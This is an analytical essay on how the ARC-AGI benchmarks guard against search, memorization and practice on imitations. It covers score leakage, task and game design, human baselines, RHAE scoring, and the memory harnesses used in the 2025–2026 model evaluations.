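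The 49% is a rough estimate of how much of the test search could solve. No single entry came close to it, and some teams may have solved a task with a trick that worked only on that task. But the teams in 2020 had limited computing time, and better libraries of operations would have solved more tasks. Chollet and colleagues conclude that nearly half the tasks might be vulnerable to search, in which case much of a high score could reflect computing power.

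They also found the test too easy for strong human solvers, who solved over 97% of the tasks without much effort, so it could not distinguish between them.

The public evaluation tasks also seemed easier than the fully private ones, which makes memorization hard to detect. Poetiq, an AI startup, noticed that many language models do significantly worse on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks than on the public ones. The Decoder suggests that the models had probably seen the public tasks in training. That may be right, but if the public tasks are also easier, a model that had never seen any of them would still do worse on the semi-private ones.

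### How much a score gives away

The 10,000 or so scores on ARC-AGI-1's 100 fully private tasks can have revealed only a limited amount of information. If each task is marked right or wrong, a score is one of 101 values, from 0 to 100, so it carries at most log2(101), or about 6.7 bits. It carries less if the contestant could have predicted it, and someone who was almost sure of scoring 30 learns next to nothing from a 30.

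A set of 10,000 scores can reveal at most about 67,000 bits of information. A 12-by-12 output grid in ten colours takes at most 478 bits, and 100 of them take about 48,000, so the scores could in theory have revealed every answer. They revealed far less because most scores were predictable, rival teams did not pool what they learned, and entrants were presumably trying to solve tasks, not to extract answers.

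A contestant can realistically learn which methods suit the hidden tasks. Suppose a team adds a routine for completing symmetrical patterns, changes nothing else, and sees its score rise from 30 to 34. The hidden set must contain at least four tasks where the routine helps, so the team has good reason to write more routines of that kind.

A team can also fit its program to the hidden tasks without learning anything about them. Suppose every version of a program solves the same 20 tasks and has an even chance of solving each of 20 others. The average score is 30, but the best of 100 versions will typically score about 35 by luck. If the team keeps that version, its score will probably fall to about 30 on new tasks.

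For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation replaced the hidden tasks and changed which scores contestants see. During the 2025 competition, the leaderboard showed only their scores on the 120 semi-private tasks. The scores on the 120 fully private tasks, which decide the ranking, stayed hidden until the competition ended. This largely closes the leak from the fully private set.

The 2025 competition drew 15,154 entries. A score on the 120 semi-private tasks carries at most 6.9 bits, so the entries' scores could have revealed up to about 105,000 bits about that set, more than in all the ARC-AGI-1 competitions combined. Partial credit for tasks with several test inputs would raise this limit. Such leakage no longer distorts the final ranking much, but ARC Prize uses the same semi-private tasks to test commercial models, and the winning teams publish their code.

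### Writing the new tasks

Foundation staff and partners wrote new tasks by hand and added unused ones from earlier rounds. They made more than they needed because they expected to lose some in testing. Reviewers then compared the remaining tasks and removed redundant ones. New tasks went mainly into the hidden sets, while previously public tasks stayed public.

These steps add novelty by putting unpublished rules into the hidden sets and keeping the rules different from one another. How much they add is unknown. Chollet and colleagues write that every task is entirely novel "to the best of our knowledge", but they report no measurement of how different the hidden tasks are from the public ones. Chollet had admitted to the same gap in 2019.

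ARC-AGI-2 targets kinds of reasoning that were rare in ARC-AGI-1. Some tasks require the solver to apply several rules at once. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In other tasks, each step depends on the result of the previous one. For example, one task involves placing objects in sequence, and the solver can't tell where the fifth goes without placing the first four.

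In other tasks, the rule depends on context. For example, shapes might stack on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outlines. Others contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to find in the grid itself. In one task, small rectangles with holes serve as a key, and a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes.

The earlier task with the blue square and the red cell could be made harder along these lines. A border around the grid could determine whether the larger or the smaller shape changes colour, and a key in the corner could show which new colour replaces the old one. Each part would still be simple, but the solver would have to work out how the parts depend on each other.

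Combining rules in this way adds difficulty and some novelty. By the earlier calculation, identifying a chain of three blocks from a set of 160 takes about 22 bits, and each further block adds 7.3 bits. Going from three blocks to six lengthens an exhaustive search from seven minutes to about 53 years. A developer who wants to cover the possible tasks with practice material would need about four million times as many practice tasks. But the blocks may all be familiar, and a system that has learned to chain familiar blocks reliably could solve such a task using only ideas it had practised.

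Bigger grids and more objects make tasks harder without making their rules new. Chollet and colleagues point out that ARC-AGI-2 tasks would take more bits to compress than ARC-AGI-1 tasks. This does not show that the rules are newer, since a grid with thirty scattered objects takes more bits than one with three even if the rule is the same.

### Did the new tasks stop search?

Chollet and colleagues say they designed the tasks to resist brute-force search. In describing how they selected tasks, they don't mention running a search program on the candidates and discarding the ones it solved. Such a filter would have guaranteed a minimum of novelty, because if a search through a million programs fails, the solution is not among them, and someone with the same operations still needs at least 20 bits to find it. Designing tasks to resist search relies instead on the designers' judgment of what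 a search can find.

The tasks in ARC-AGI-2 were much harder than those in ARC-AGI-1 for every method of the time, and the scores give no sign that they were especially hard for search. The winning program of 2020, which relied on search, solved 17% of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-1 but only 1.6% of those in ARC-AGI-2, or about two out of 120. The ARChitects' 2024 system fell from 56% to 2.5%, and o3 at medium effort fell from 53% to 3%. Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as mostly noise, so the three were practically level on ARC-AGI-2.

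Search later became useful again, with language models proposing the programs to try. In Poetiq's system, a language model writes a program for the task, runs it, checks the result and corrects the errors. The system then combines several such runs. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) verified that this raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost rose from $0.81 to about $31 per task. Trying every long program is still infeasible, but the system can try far fewer because the model proposes likely ones.

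### Testing on people and matching the sets

Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people worked on candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 in a conference room, up to 34 at a time. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, and 62% of the attempts were correct. Correct attempts typically took a little over two minutes. A task could advance only if at least two people each solved one or more of its test inputs within two tries.

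The researchers found no clear link between people's results and their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. This supports the view that the tasks don't require specialist knowledge.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* argues that the official leaderboard should list people at about 53% instead of 100%. It also objects that the payments discouraged effort, since people who had a fixed time and were paid for each solved task could earn the most by skipping hard ones. The researchers who ran the human tests counted any task that a person viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a task after that lowered the average. But they dropped tasks that too few people solved, which raised it. A patient person's score on the final tasks could therefore be well above or below the reported averages.

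It is easy to make a test hard for machines by writing puzzles that nobody can solve. Human testing guards against this, but it does not make the puzzles more novel.

The Foundation also used the results to match the difficulty of the public, semi-private and fully private evaluation sets. For each task, it calculated the share of people who solved it completely, then divided the tasks so that the sets' averages differed by at most one percentage point. With only two to ten people per task, these averages are uncertain. If six people tried each task, chance would typically shift the difference between two sets by about two points. The sets may also differ more in difficulty for machines than for people. For example, a set with larger grids could be harder for a language model that reads them as text.

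Matching makes a test neither newer nor harder, but it does make a gap between public and hidden scores better evidence of memorization.

### From 3% to 90%

The table shows commercial models' scores on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The November 2025 figures are from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), and the last row is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Date | Model | Score |
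|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude 3.7 (Anthropic) | 0.9% |
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort (OpenAI) | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31.1% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview (Google) | 45.1% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, maximum effort (Anthropic) | 90.4% |

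ARC Prize called Opus 5's result competitive with those of earlier leaders, though at a slightly higher cost. At its high setting, one step below the maximum, Opus 5 scored 88.3%. Scores in the offline competition trailed by some months. NVARC scored 24% in 2025, and Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

Scores rose from 3% to 85% in nine months. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis* concluded from the November scores that Google had used a major breakthrough to train its models. ARC Prize also accepts that reasoning models had become better at unfamiliar problems, but it thinks part of the rise came from practice on ARC itself.

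### Gemini 3 and the colour code

In its prompt for language models, ARC Prize does not mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each digit stands for. But in one of ARC Prize's tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC does use green for 3 and magenta for 6.

This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone assigning ten colours to ten digits at random would get both right once in 90 tries. ARC's colour code isn't a common convention elsewhere, either. The standard codes for text terminals, for instance, use 2 for green and 5 for magenta. Gemini 3 had evidently learned ARC's code in training and recognized the puzzles by their format.

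ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model, and that this kind of familiarity was helping models solve both versions of the test. The quotation supports the first conclusion much better than the second, because the code only matches ten digits to ten colors, and knowing that 3 means green does not reveal a puzzle's rule.

The familiarity may also be unintentional. The public ARC-AGI-1 tasks have been online since 2019, and people have published many programs, papers and discussions about them. A company that trains on large parts of the web will pick up some of this material, including the colour code.

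Some companies have also deliberately trained models on ARC, which the public training set allows. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues cite reports that Claude Opus 4.6, like o3, was trained on ARC-AGI-1's training tasks, and think other leading models have probably had similar exposure. There is little doubt, then, that the models had been exposed to ARC before, but there is disagreement over how much training they had on it and how much that contributed to their scores.

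In December 2025, ARC Prize said it could not tell whether the exposure was incidental or intentional, and was not sure how much the exposure helped. Chollet and colleagues said much the same in their report on the 2025 competition. Both attribute the problem to training on a lot of public data and to hidden tasks that are too similar to the public ones.

### Practising on a million imitations

In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* raised the more specific possibility that developers had trained models on tasks generated for that purpose. This training would involve repeated rounds of generating tasks, solving them, checking the answers and training on the reasoning that worked. A developer could check the answers by running a program, supplied with each task, that applies the task's rule.

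Training on the reasoning is more useful than training on the answers. The answer to the recolouring task, a blue L, doesn't help with any other puzzle. The reasoning might be to list the objects, compare their sizes, identify which colour remains, and check the idea on the second example. That procedure works on thousands of puzzles. After enough rounds, the model has a well-practised method for ARC tasks in general and may also have trained on puzzles similar to many of the hidden ones.

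The cost would not be an obstacle. At o3's 56,000 tokens per attempt, trying each of a million tasks once would take 56 billion tokens. That would cost about $4.5 million even at the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize used for o3 in 2024, and a company pays less than the list price to run its own model.

*ARC-AGI-3* says its makers believe leading models had practised densely enough to take such a shortcut, whether or not anyone intended it. The only evidence it gives is the colour code, which Gemini 3 could have learned from either public files or generated tasks. No company has confirmed using this loop on ARC-like puzzles.

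Other results from 2025 do not settle the matter either. ARC Prize points out that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at a major programming contest that year. It sees a common pattern, in that both fields give the models plenty of relevant knowledge and a reliable way to check answers. But better reasoning alone could also explain why the models improved at mathematics, programming and puzzles at the same time.

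A model may solve a task with very little reasoning because the task is familiar to it or because the task is easy. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task.

### Tests for familiarity

One way to test for familiarity is to change how the puzzles look. In a study they call preliminary, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 symbols instead of digits, and its score fell proportionally about twice as much on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1. If memory of particular tasks were the main cause, one might expect a larger proportional drop on ARC-AGI-1, whose tasks had been online for over five years longer. The pattern fits at least as well with a general weakness in reading symbols, which would lower scores more on larger and more complicated grids.

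Exchanging the digits among themselves, so that 3 becomes 7 and 7 becomes 4, for example, would be more informative. The 0 should stay in place because it usually marks the background. The model would still be reading digits, so any drop in its score would have to come from losing the familiar code. Researchers could also give the model unrelated grid problems written in punctuation. If punctuation lowered its score just as much on those, familiarity with ARC would not be the reason.

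Even these tests would detect only superficial familiarity. Developers who train on ARC tasks routinely recolour them, as NVARC did, and a model trained on millions of recoloured puzzles would probably handle a new colour code easily.

Another test is to compare results on public and hidden tasks, which is possible because ARC-AGI-2's sets are matched. ARC Prize's task-by-task results show that Opus 5 at maximum effort solved 114 of the 120 public evaluation tasks (95%), compared with 90.4% on the semi-private set. At high effort, it solved 109 public tasks (90.8%), compared with 88.3% on the semi-private set. Differences of two to five points could easily be due to chance in sets of this size, so Opus 5 does not seem to have relied heavily on remembering the public tasks.

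However, this comparison cannot detect whether a model has practiced on imitations of the tasks. A model that had solved a million similar puzzles would do equally well on both sets, because neither would be more familiar to it.

A third option is to write new tasks. For *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues wrote the 50 tasks of P-ARC by hand, each with its own example generator and verifier. They judge the tasks to lie between the two ARC versions in difficulty. A model that had only memorized the published tasks should do badly on P-ARC. But P-ARC has the same format and similar kinds of rules, so dense practice would help there too, and later models may train on the set because it is now public. To avoid these problems, *ARC-AGI-3* recommends hidden tasks that differ in kind from anything published.

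### Claude Fable 5 and data retention

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 ARC Prize declined to send its private test set to Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, because the conditions of use required data retention. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it found a way to test the model without handing over the tasks.

Such a test would reveal far more than a leaderboard score, because the company would receive the tasks themselves. A task with three solved examples and one test input, all on 15-by-15 grids, takes about 5,200 bits to write down without compression. A set of 120 such tasks takes roughly 630,000 bits, six times the most that all the scores of the 2025 competition could reveal. The company would not receive the correct answers, but its staff or its own model could work out most of them.

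This does not mean that Anthropic would have trained on the tasks, but a stored copy can end up in a training set by mistake or reach people who were never meant to have it. When a company agrees not to keep the data, ARC Prize still has to take its word for it, but there should be no copy to misuse. The refusal left one of the leading models of the time without an official score.

ARC Prize seems to have tested Fable 5 soon afterwards. In late July, The Decoder reported in a headline, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, that Opus 5 had beaten Fable 5 on an ARC Prize benchmark, so Fable 5 must have had a score by then. It is unclear whether Anthropic waived the retention requirement or ARC Prize accepted it. If ARC Prize accepted it, Anthropic may have kept a copy of tasks that ARC Prize still needs to test later models.

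## How ARC-AGI-3's games are made to be new

For ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, the Foundation replaced the grid tasks with games, which ARC Prize described as having no instructions, rules or stated goals. The Foundation also deliberately made the hidden games unlike the published ones, which it had not done with the grid tasks.

### What the player gets

Depending on the game, the player can press arrow keys or one extra action key, click a cell of the 64-by-64 grid, undo a move or restart the level. The grid changes only when the player acts, and the same moves always have the same effect. AI models are told in their prompt that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to send a move. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, human testers got the same information.

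In the public game BP35, the player controls a figure that moves sideways if the next cell is free and stops at solid blocks. Gravity can pull the figure upwards, and clicking on a green support removes it. A new player knows none of this and even has to work out which patch of colour is the figure.

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, listed 354 such mechanisms in the 25 public games, or about 14 per game. Each game has six to ten levels (183 in total), and later levels add mechanisms or combine earlier ones. The count of mechanisms includes some ordinary rules, such as that a solid block stops the figure, so it overstates how many new ideas the games contain.

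Players of a game have to decide what to try, whereas solvers of a grid task have all the solved examples from the start. Liu and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played. In the 144 games they completed, about 9% of the moves were made only to learn something, and another 28% were made both to learn something and to pursue a goal.

### Making the games

The Foundation set up its own studio and credits 17 developers. Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers, helped with early ideas. Predicting the new games would mean guessing the habits of 17 people instead of mostly Chollet's, although all of them worked under the same restrictions.

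A developer turned an idea for a game into a program and recorded some winning and losing playthroughs. Software replayed the recordings to check that the same moves still gave the same results, and it also played at random to find crashes. Human testers then tried the game. If too few of them could finish it, it went back to its developer.

Besides avoiding language and familiar symbols, the developers had to make the games unlike existing ones. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a proposal that Chollet co-wrote, explains that if a system recognizes chess or an old Atari game, it can reuse what it knows about the game or follow strategy guides posted online. The proposal therefore doesn't count a new level of a familiar game as a novel game. It defines a novel game as one whose rules, object properties or goal are unknown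 at the start or change during play.

The public games don't fully meet this standard. Liu and colleagues also studied published runs by AI agents. One agent compared the game LF52 to peg solitaire, in which pegs jump over one another, and another interpreted FT09 as a version of Lights Out, in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. Humans made comparisons with things outside the game in 26% of their games, and agents did so in 22% of their successful ones.

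Comparing a new game to a familiar one doesn't necessarily reveal how it works. One BP35 player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it and dropped the idea. In the games played by humans, players had correctly recognized only 57 of 1,425 mechanisms (4%) before first triggering them, and they learned nearly all the rest by playing.

For five combinations of model and harness, the figure was between 7% and 11%. The models' training data may cover more games than most people know, or it may include these public games. Models also write down more of their guesses than people do, which makes early recognition easier to detect.

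Ying and colleagues would also accept games made by changing the rules of popular ones, partly because that takes less work than starting from scratch. The Foundation's rule against games that resemble existing ones excludes at least the closest variants.

### When are two games too alike?

The Foundation also compares its games with one another. It considers two games too alike if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. In symbols, let *a* and *b* be the lengths of the separate programs and *j* the length of the joint one. The pair fails if

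*j* ≤ (*a* + *b*) / 2

Almost no pair of games can fail this requirement if the separate programs are as short as possible. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so *j* can't be smaller than *a* or *b*. If *a* and *b* differ, their average is smaller than the larger of them, and so smaller than *j*. The joint program can therefore be as short as the average only if all three programs are equally long.

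Suppose the shortest programs for two maze games have 200 lines each and share 140 of them. The joint program needs the 140 shared lines plus 60 for each game, or 260 in total. That is only 35% shorter than the two separate programs' 400 lines, so the pair passes. Yet a developer who had solved the first game would need only 60 new lines for the second. Chollet's formula would put the second game's generalization difficulty at roughly 60/200, or 0.3. Even if the programs shared 199 of their 200 lines, the joint program would have 201 lines and the pair would still pass.

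The test also fails to catch a game that is entirely contained in another. If a plain maze takes 100 lines of code and a maze with guards and keys takes 300, including the same 100, a joint program for both takes 300 lines instead of 400. That saves 25%, so the pair passes even though the plain maze adds nothing.

No one knows the shortest program for a game, so the designers can compare only programs that someone has written or could imagine writing. A pair of games can fail the test because these programs may be longer than necessary. Suppose someone has written 200 lines of special cases for each of two mazes. A 150-line program that finds a path through any maze would solve both, and the designers would have to drop or change one of the games. In practice, the test catches games that look different but have the same rules, but not games that merely share most of their rules.

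It can detect the first kind only if the programs must also work on new levels. The games are deterministic, so a list of winning moves also counts as a program that solves a game. With four arrow keys, each move takes two bits, so 350 moves take 700 bits, or less than 90 characters of text. That is probably shorter than any program that computes the moves. Two games with identical rules may have winning lists with little in common, so comparing the lists would miss the duplicate.

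Checking games in pairs can also miss a game that combines parts of several earlier ones. A third 200-line game might share 100 lines with one game and its other 100 lines with a second. In each pair, the joint program would be only 25% shorter than the two separate programs, but someone who knew both earlier games would find nothing new in the third except the combination. As with the grid tasks, a developer might be able to cover many games with a modest number of building blocks.

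A stricter test could divide the number of shared lines by the length of the shorter program. The two mazes with 140 shared lines would overlap by 70%, and the plain maze would overlap completely with the one that has guards. But the test would have to leave out the code that all the programs need for reading the grid and tracking objects, or it could reject games with unrelated rules.

### Could random play win?

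A system can sometimes win an unfamiliar game by luck. In a contest the Foundation held in 2025 with a few early games, the two best entries tried as many moves as they could to find a winning sequence. The Foundation therefore set a rule that random play should solve a level of the final games no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

To check this, software maps the positions that a player can reach. It tries every move from the opening position, records where each one leads, and then does the same from each new position. If two routes lead to the same position, the map shows it only once. The map is then used to calculate the chance of winning with random moves. That chance is 1 for a won position and 0 for a lost one. For any other position, it is the average of the chances for the positions its moves lead to.

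Some levels are too large to map completely, but a partial map still sets bounds on the chance of winning by random play. Counting the unexplored positions as losses gives the lowest possible chance, and counting them as wins gives the highest. The designers could also estimate the chance by having a program play at random. ARC Prize reports that its toolkit runs the games at more than 2,000 frames per second. If each move takes one frame, 10,000 attempts of 50 moves each would take about four minutes.

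The Foundation illustrates the method by mapping the first level of LS20, a public game. Random play wins that level once in 355 attempts, which breaks the limit. The Foundation may have made an exception, since it wants first levels to be trivial and had already released LS20 in the 2025 preview.

The limit prevents lucky wins but doesn't make a game new, since random play would fail at many familiar games too.

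### Testing on people

For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation had tested people in large groups, months apart. For ARC-AGI-3, it invited smaller groups to a centre in San Francisco three times a week, so developers could quickly change a game and try it on new people. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The later post by ARC Prize puts the number of participants at 458, with no explanation for the difference.

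Each person had one attempt at a game, lasting up to 30 minutes. A second attempt would partly measure memory. During the preview, ARC Prize had collected data from people who played online. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* acknowledges that some of them may have practised before logging in, so ARC Prize did not use those data for the official scores.

When fewer than two people finished a game, the team looked for the level where most people had given up and watched recordings to see what had confused them. The final benchmark contains 135 of the 414 candidates.

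Requiring at least two of ten testers to finish a game is a low bar, because a game that only one person in ten could finish would still have a 26% chance of meeting it. In ARC Prize's records, 145 of 342 attempts at the public games (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried R11L finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried BP35 did. The share of attempts that reach the end is probably lower for the hidden games, which are harder.

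Human testing also limits how strange a game can be. Ying and colleagues want games to be intuitive for ordinary players, partly to keep designers from making up arbitrary rules. But the more a game differs from anything players know, the less likely they are to work it out in half an hour.

Liu and colleagues think the games could be made more novel. They point out that players can understand many of the current mechanisms from a single visible change nearby. They suggest games that contradict common expectations, or in which the effect of a move appears only later. Players would then have to gather evidence over many moves, and knowledge of other games would help them less.

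### Why the hidden games differ from the public ones

The Foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, or more than four for each public one. In ARC-AGI-2, the proportion is the other way round. (The Foundation gives the ratio for ARC-AGI-2 as roughly ten to one, which is about right if one counts only one of the two hidden sets.)

ARC-AGI-3's public games are meant to show people what the test is like, whereas ARC-AGI-2's public tasks were largely training material. The Foundation therefore chose easier and more entertaining games for the public set. It also released a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves, to show that a score on them is not evidence of intelligence.

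The hidden games are considerably harder than the 25 public ones. The Foundation also describes them as out-of-distribution, because they use a wider range of mechanics and share few with the public games. This is its main defence against dense practice, since imitations of the public games should leave much of the hidden set uncovered.

Outsiders can't check how different the hidden games are from the public ones, but the Foundation could give a rough measure without revealing any game. Liu and colleagues catalogued 354 mechanisms in the public games. The Foundation could catalogue the hidden games in the same way and publish the share of their mechanisms that are not among the 354. This would work best if it left out basic mechanisms such as walking and bumping into walls.

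Making the sets different also makes memorization harder to detect. A model should score higher on the easier public games even if it has never encountered them before, so a gap between public and hidden scores is weak evidence of memorization, unlike with ARC-AGI-2's matched sets.

The hidden games may not stay unfamiliar for long. Ying and colleagues call this kind of novelty short-lived, because games become familiar as people and AI systems gain experience with their mechanics. Developers could also practise on generated games with mechanics that the public games lack, some of which would probably resemble the hidden ones.

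### Counting moves

Even if a game is new, a system might get through it by trying nearly everything. The Foundation therefore makes the score depend on the number of moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* calls the measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, and gives this formula for a completed level:

level score = (human baseline ÷ system's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system needs 100, it scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. If it needs 20, it scores 25%. Without the squaring, these scores would be 10% and 50%, so a system could earn substantial credit through inefficient trial and error. A level the system doesn't finish scores zero.

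The launch rules for official tests also stop a system once it has used five times the human number of actions, mainly to save money. In the example, the system would have to stop after 50 actions and would not get its 1%. The cut-off makes little difference to the total, because a level finished right at the limit is worth only 4%.

The score for a game is an average of its level scores, each weighted by the level's number. The later levels count more because a player needs a better understanding of the game to finish them. A system that completes the first four of five levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average over all games.

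RHAE counts only actions in the game, not thinking or outside calculations. Once a system has worked out the rules, it can therefore simulate the game and search through millions of plans before its next move without penalty. But it must first learn the rules from a small number of moves, which blind search can't do.

RHAE also doesn't count practice before the test, although Chollet's formula would count it as experience. A system that had trained on a million similar games could score very well because it had little left to learn. RHAE can show efficient learning only to the extent that the games are new to the system.

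### Which people set the baseline?

At launch, the baseline was the second-best result among ten first-time players. The Foundation left out the best player to avoid relying on a freak result, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026, the Foundation switched to the median of the players who completed the level. If an even number finish, it uses the slower of the two middle results, so the baseline is the third-best result whether four or five people finish.

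Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 14, 20, 26 and 40 actions. The old baseline would be 14 and the new one 20. A system that takes 28 actions would score 25% under the old rule and 51% under the new one.

ARC Prize changed the rule because luck could affect scores. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which path was shortest, and a wrong guess made the best result impossible. The second-best player out of ten had probably guessed right, so an equally capable system could lose points by guessing wrong.

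At the same time, ARC Prize raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old maximum, a player who beat the baseline easily on every level but one still ended up below 100%. Extra points from the other levels can now make up for one weak level, but the score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%.

ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together added about half a percentage point to scores. But the best commercial models scored below 1% at launch, and a system that finishes many levels should gain more. On the hardest levels, the new baseline is no easier than the old one, because when only two or three people finish a level, the baseline is still the second-best result. These will often be the last levels of a game, which have the most weight.

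momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that the Foundation has built the human score of 100% into the test. The baseline includes only people who succeeded, so those who gave up don't lower it. This is correct, and it means that a typical person would score well below 100%. In a game that three out of ten people finish, the other seven can't get full marks however efficiently they played the earlier levels. A system that scores 60% could therefore be doing better than the average tester.

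The objection matters more for comparing AI systems with people than for how well RHAE discourages blind search. RHAE discourages blind search as long as the baseline is far below the number of moves that blind search needs, which is true under either rule.

momom2 also complains that the scoring hides superhuman performance, since a system gets little or no extra credit for needing far fewer moves than people. This seemed a minor problem at launch, when ARC Prize expected that AI systems would need many more moves than people even in games they could finish. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that this was still true of brute-force methods but that the best models, once they understood a game, generally played about as efficiently as people.

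## What the 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3 show

In March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one of ARC Prize's two test set-ups and 99.9% in the other. The set-ups use the same games but differ in how much a model can remember from one move to the next.

The first four scores in the table are the launch scores from *ARC-AGI-3*, and the next two come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The last three come from Faisal's account of the results of 4 December. Faisal does not say which set of games was used, but ARC Prize normally tests commercial models on the semi-private set.

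| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 0.1% | |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.2% | |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.4% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.4% | |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 1.5% | |
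| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December results | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December results | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| December results | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio reported in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). In July, The Decoder reported that Anthropic's earlier Fable-class models scored around 20%, but it gave 7.8% as the record that Opus 5 broke, so the Fable result was probably not official.

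ARC Prize seems to have tested the first six models in the table with a slightly different prompt. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the original prompt, GPT and Gemini models replied with only a move, leaving themselves no notes. In June, ARC Prize changed the prompt to say that a model's reply carries over to the next turn. It did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. The early GPT and Gemini scores may therefore be too low, but the Claude models did write notes under the old prompt and still scored no better than 0.5%.

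### What a model remembers between moves

On each turn, a model receives the current grid, reasons privately, and replies with a move and any notes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the Standard harness as carrying forward the notes that the model keeps. The harness discards the private reasoning after every move.

Suppose a model clicks on a blue block and a gate opens. Its private reasoning produces a plan to go through the gate, push a second block onto a marked cell, and return before the gate closes. The plan carries over to the next turn only if the model writes it into its reply. Otherwise, the model has to work it out again from the grids still available to it.

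The Standard harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most 42 grids fit. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, found that the two shortest games their agent reliably finished typically took 157 and 213 moves. Even in those games, a model would lose its record of the early levels long before the end unless it kept repeating what it had learned there.

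The Provider Adapter instead uses the memory features that a model's maker built for its customers. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation becomes too long, a summary replaces the older part, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

OpenAI had argued for retaining the model's reasoning between turns and using compaction in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. On the easier public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI turned on both features. It also produced only a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn.

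This created a problem for the Foundation, which had announced in April that it would not use a harness for official scores because a future general intelligence should not need special help. According to The Decoder, Chollet answered that settings are acceptable if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them, but that harnesses made for the benchmark are not. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but thought this tolerable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both set-ups.

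ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows its scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
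| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort hardly affects scores with the adapter, but it affects them a great deal with the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning switched off as it did at low effort, the reverse of the expected order. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

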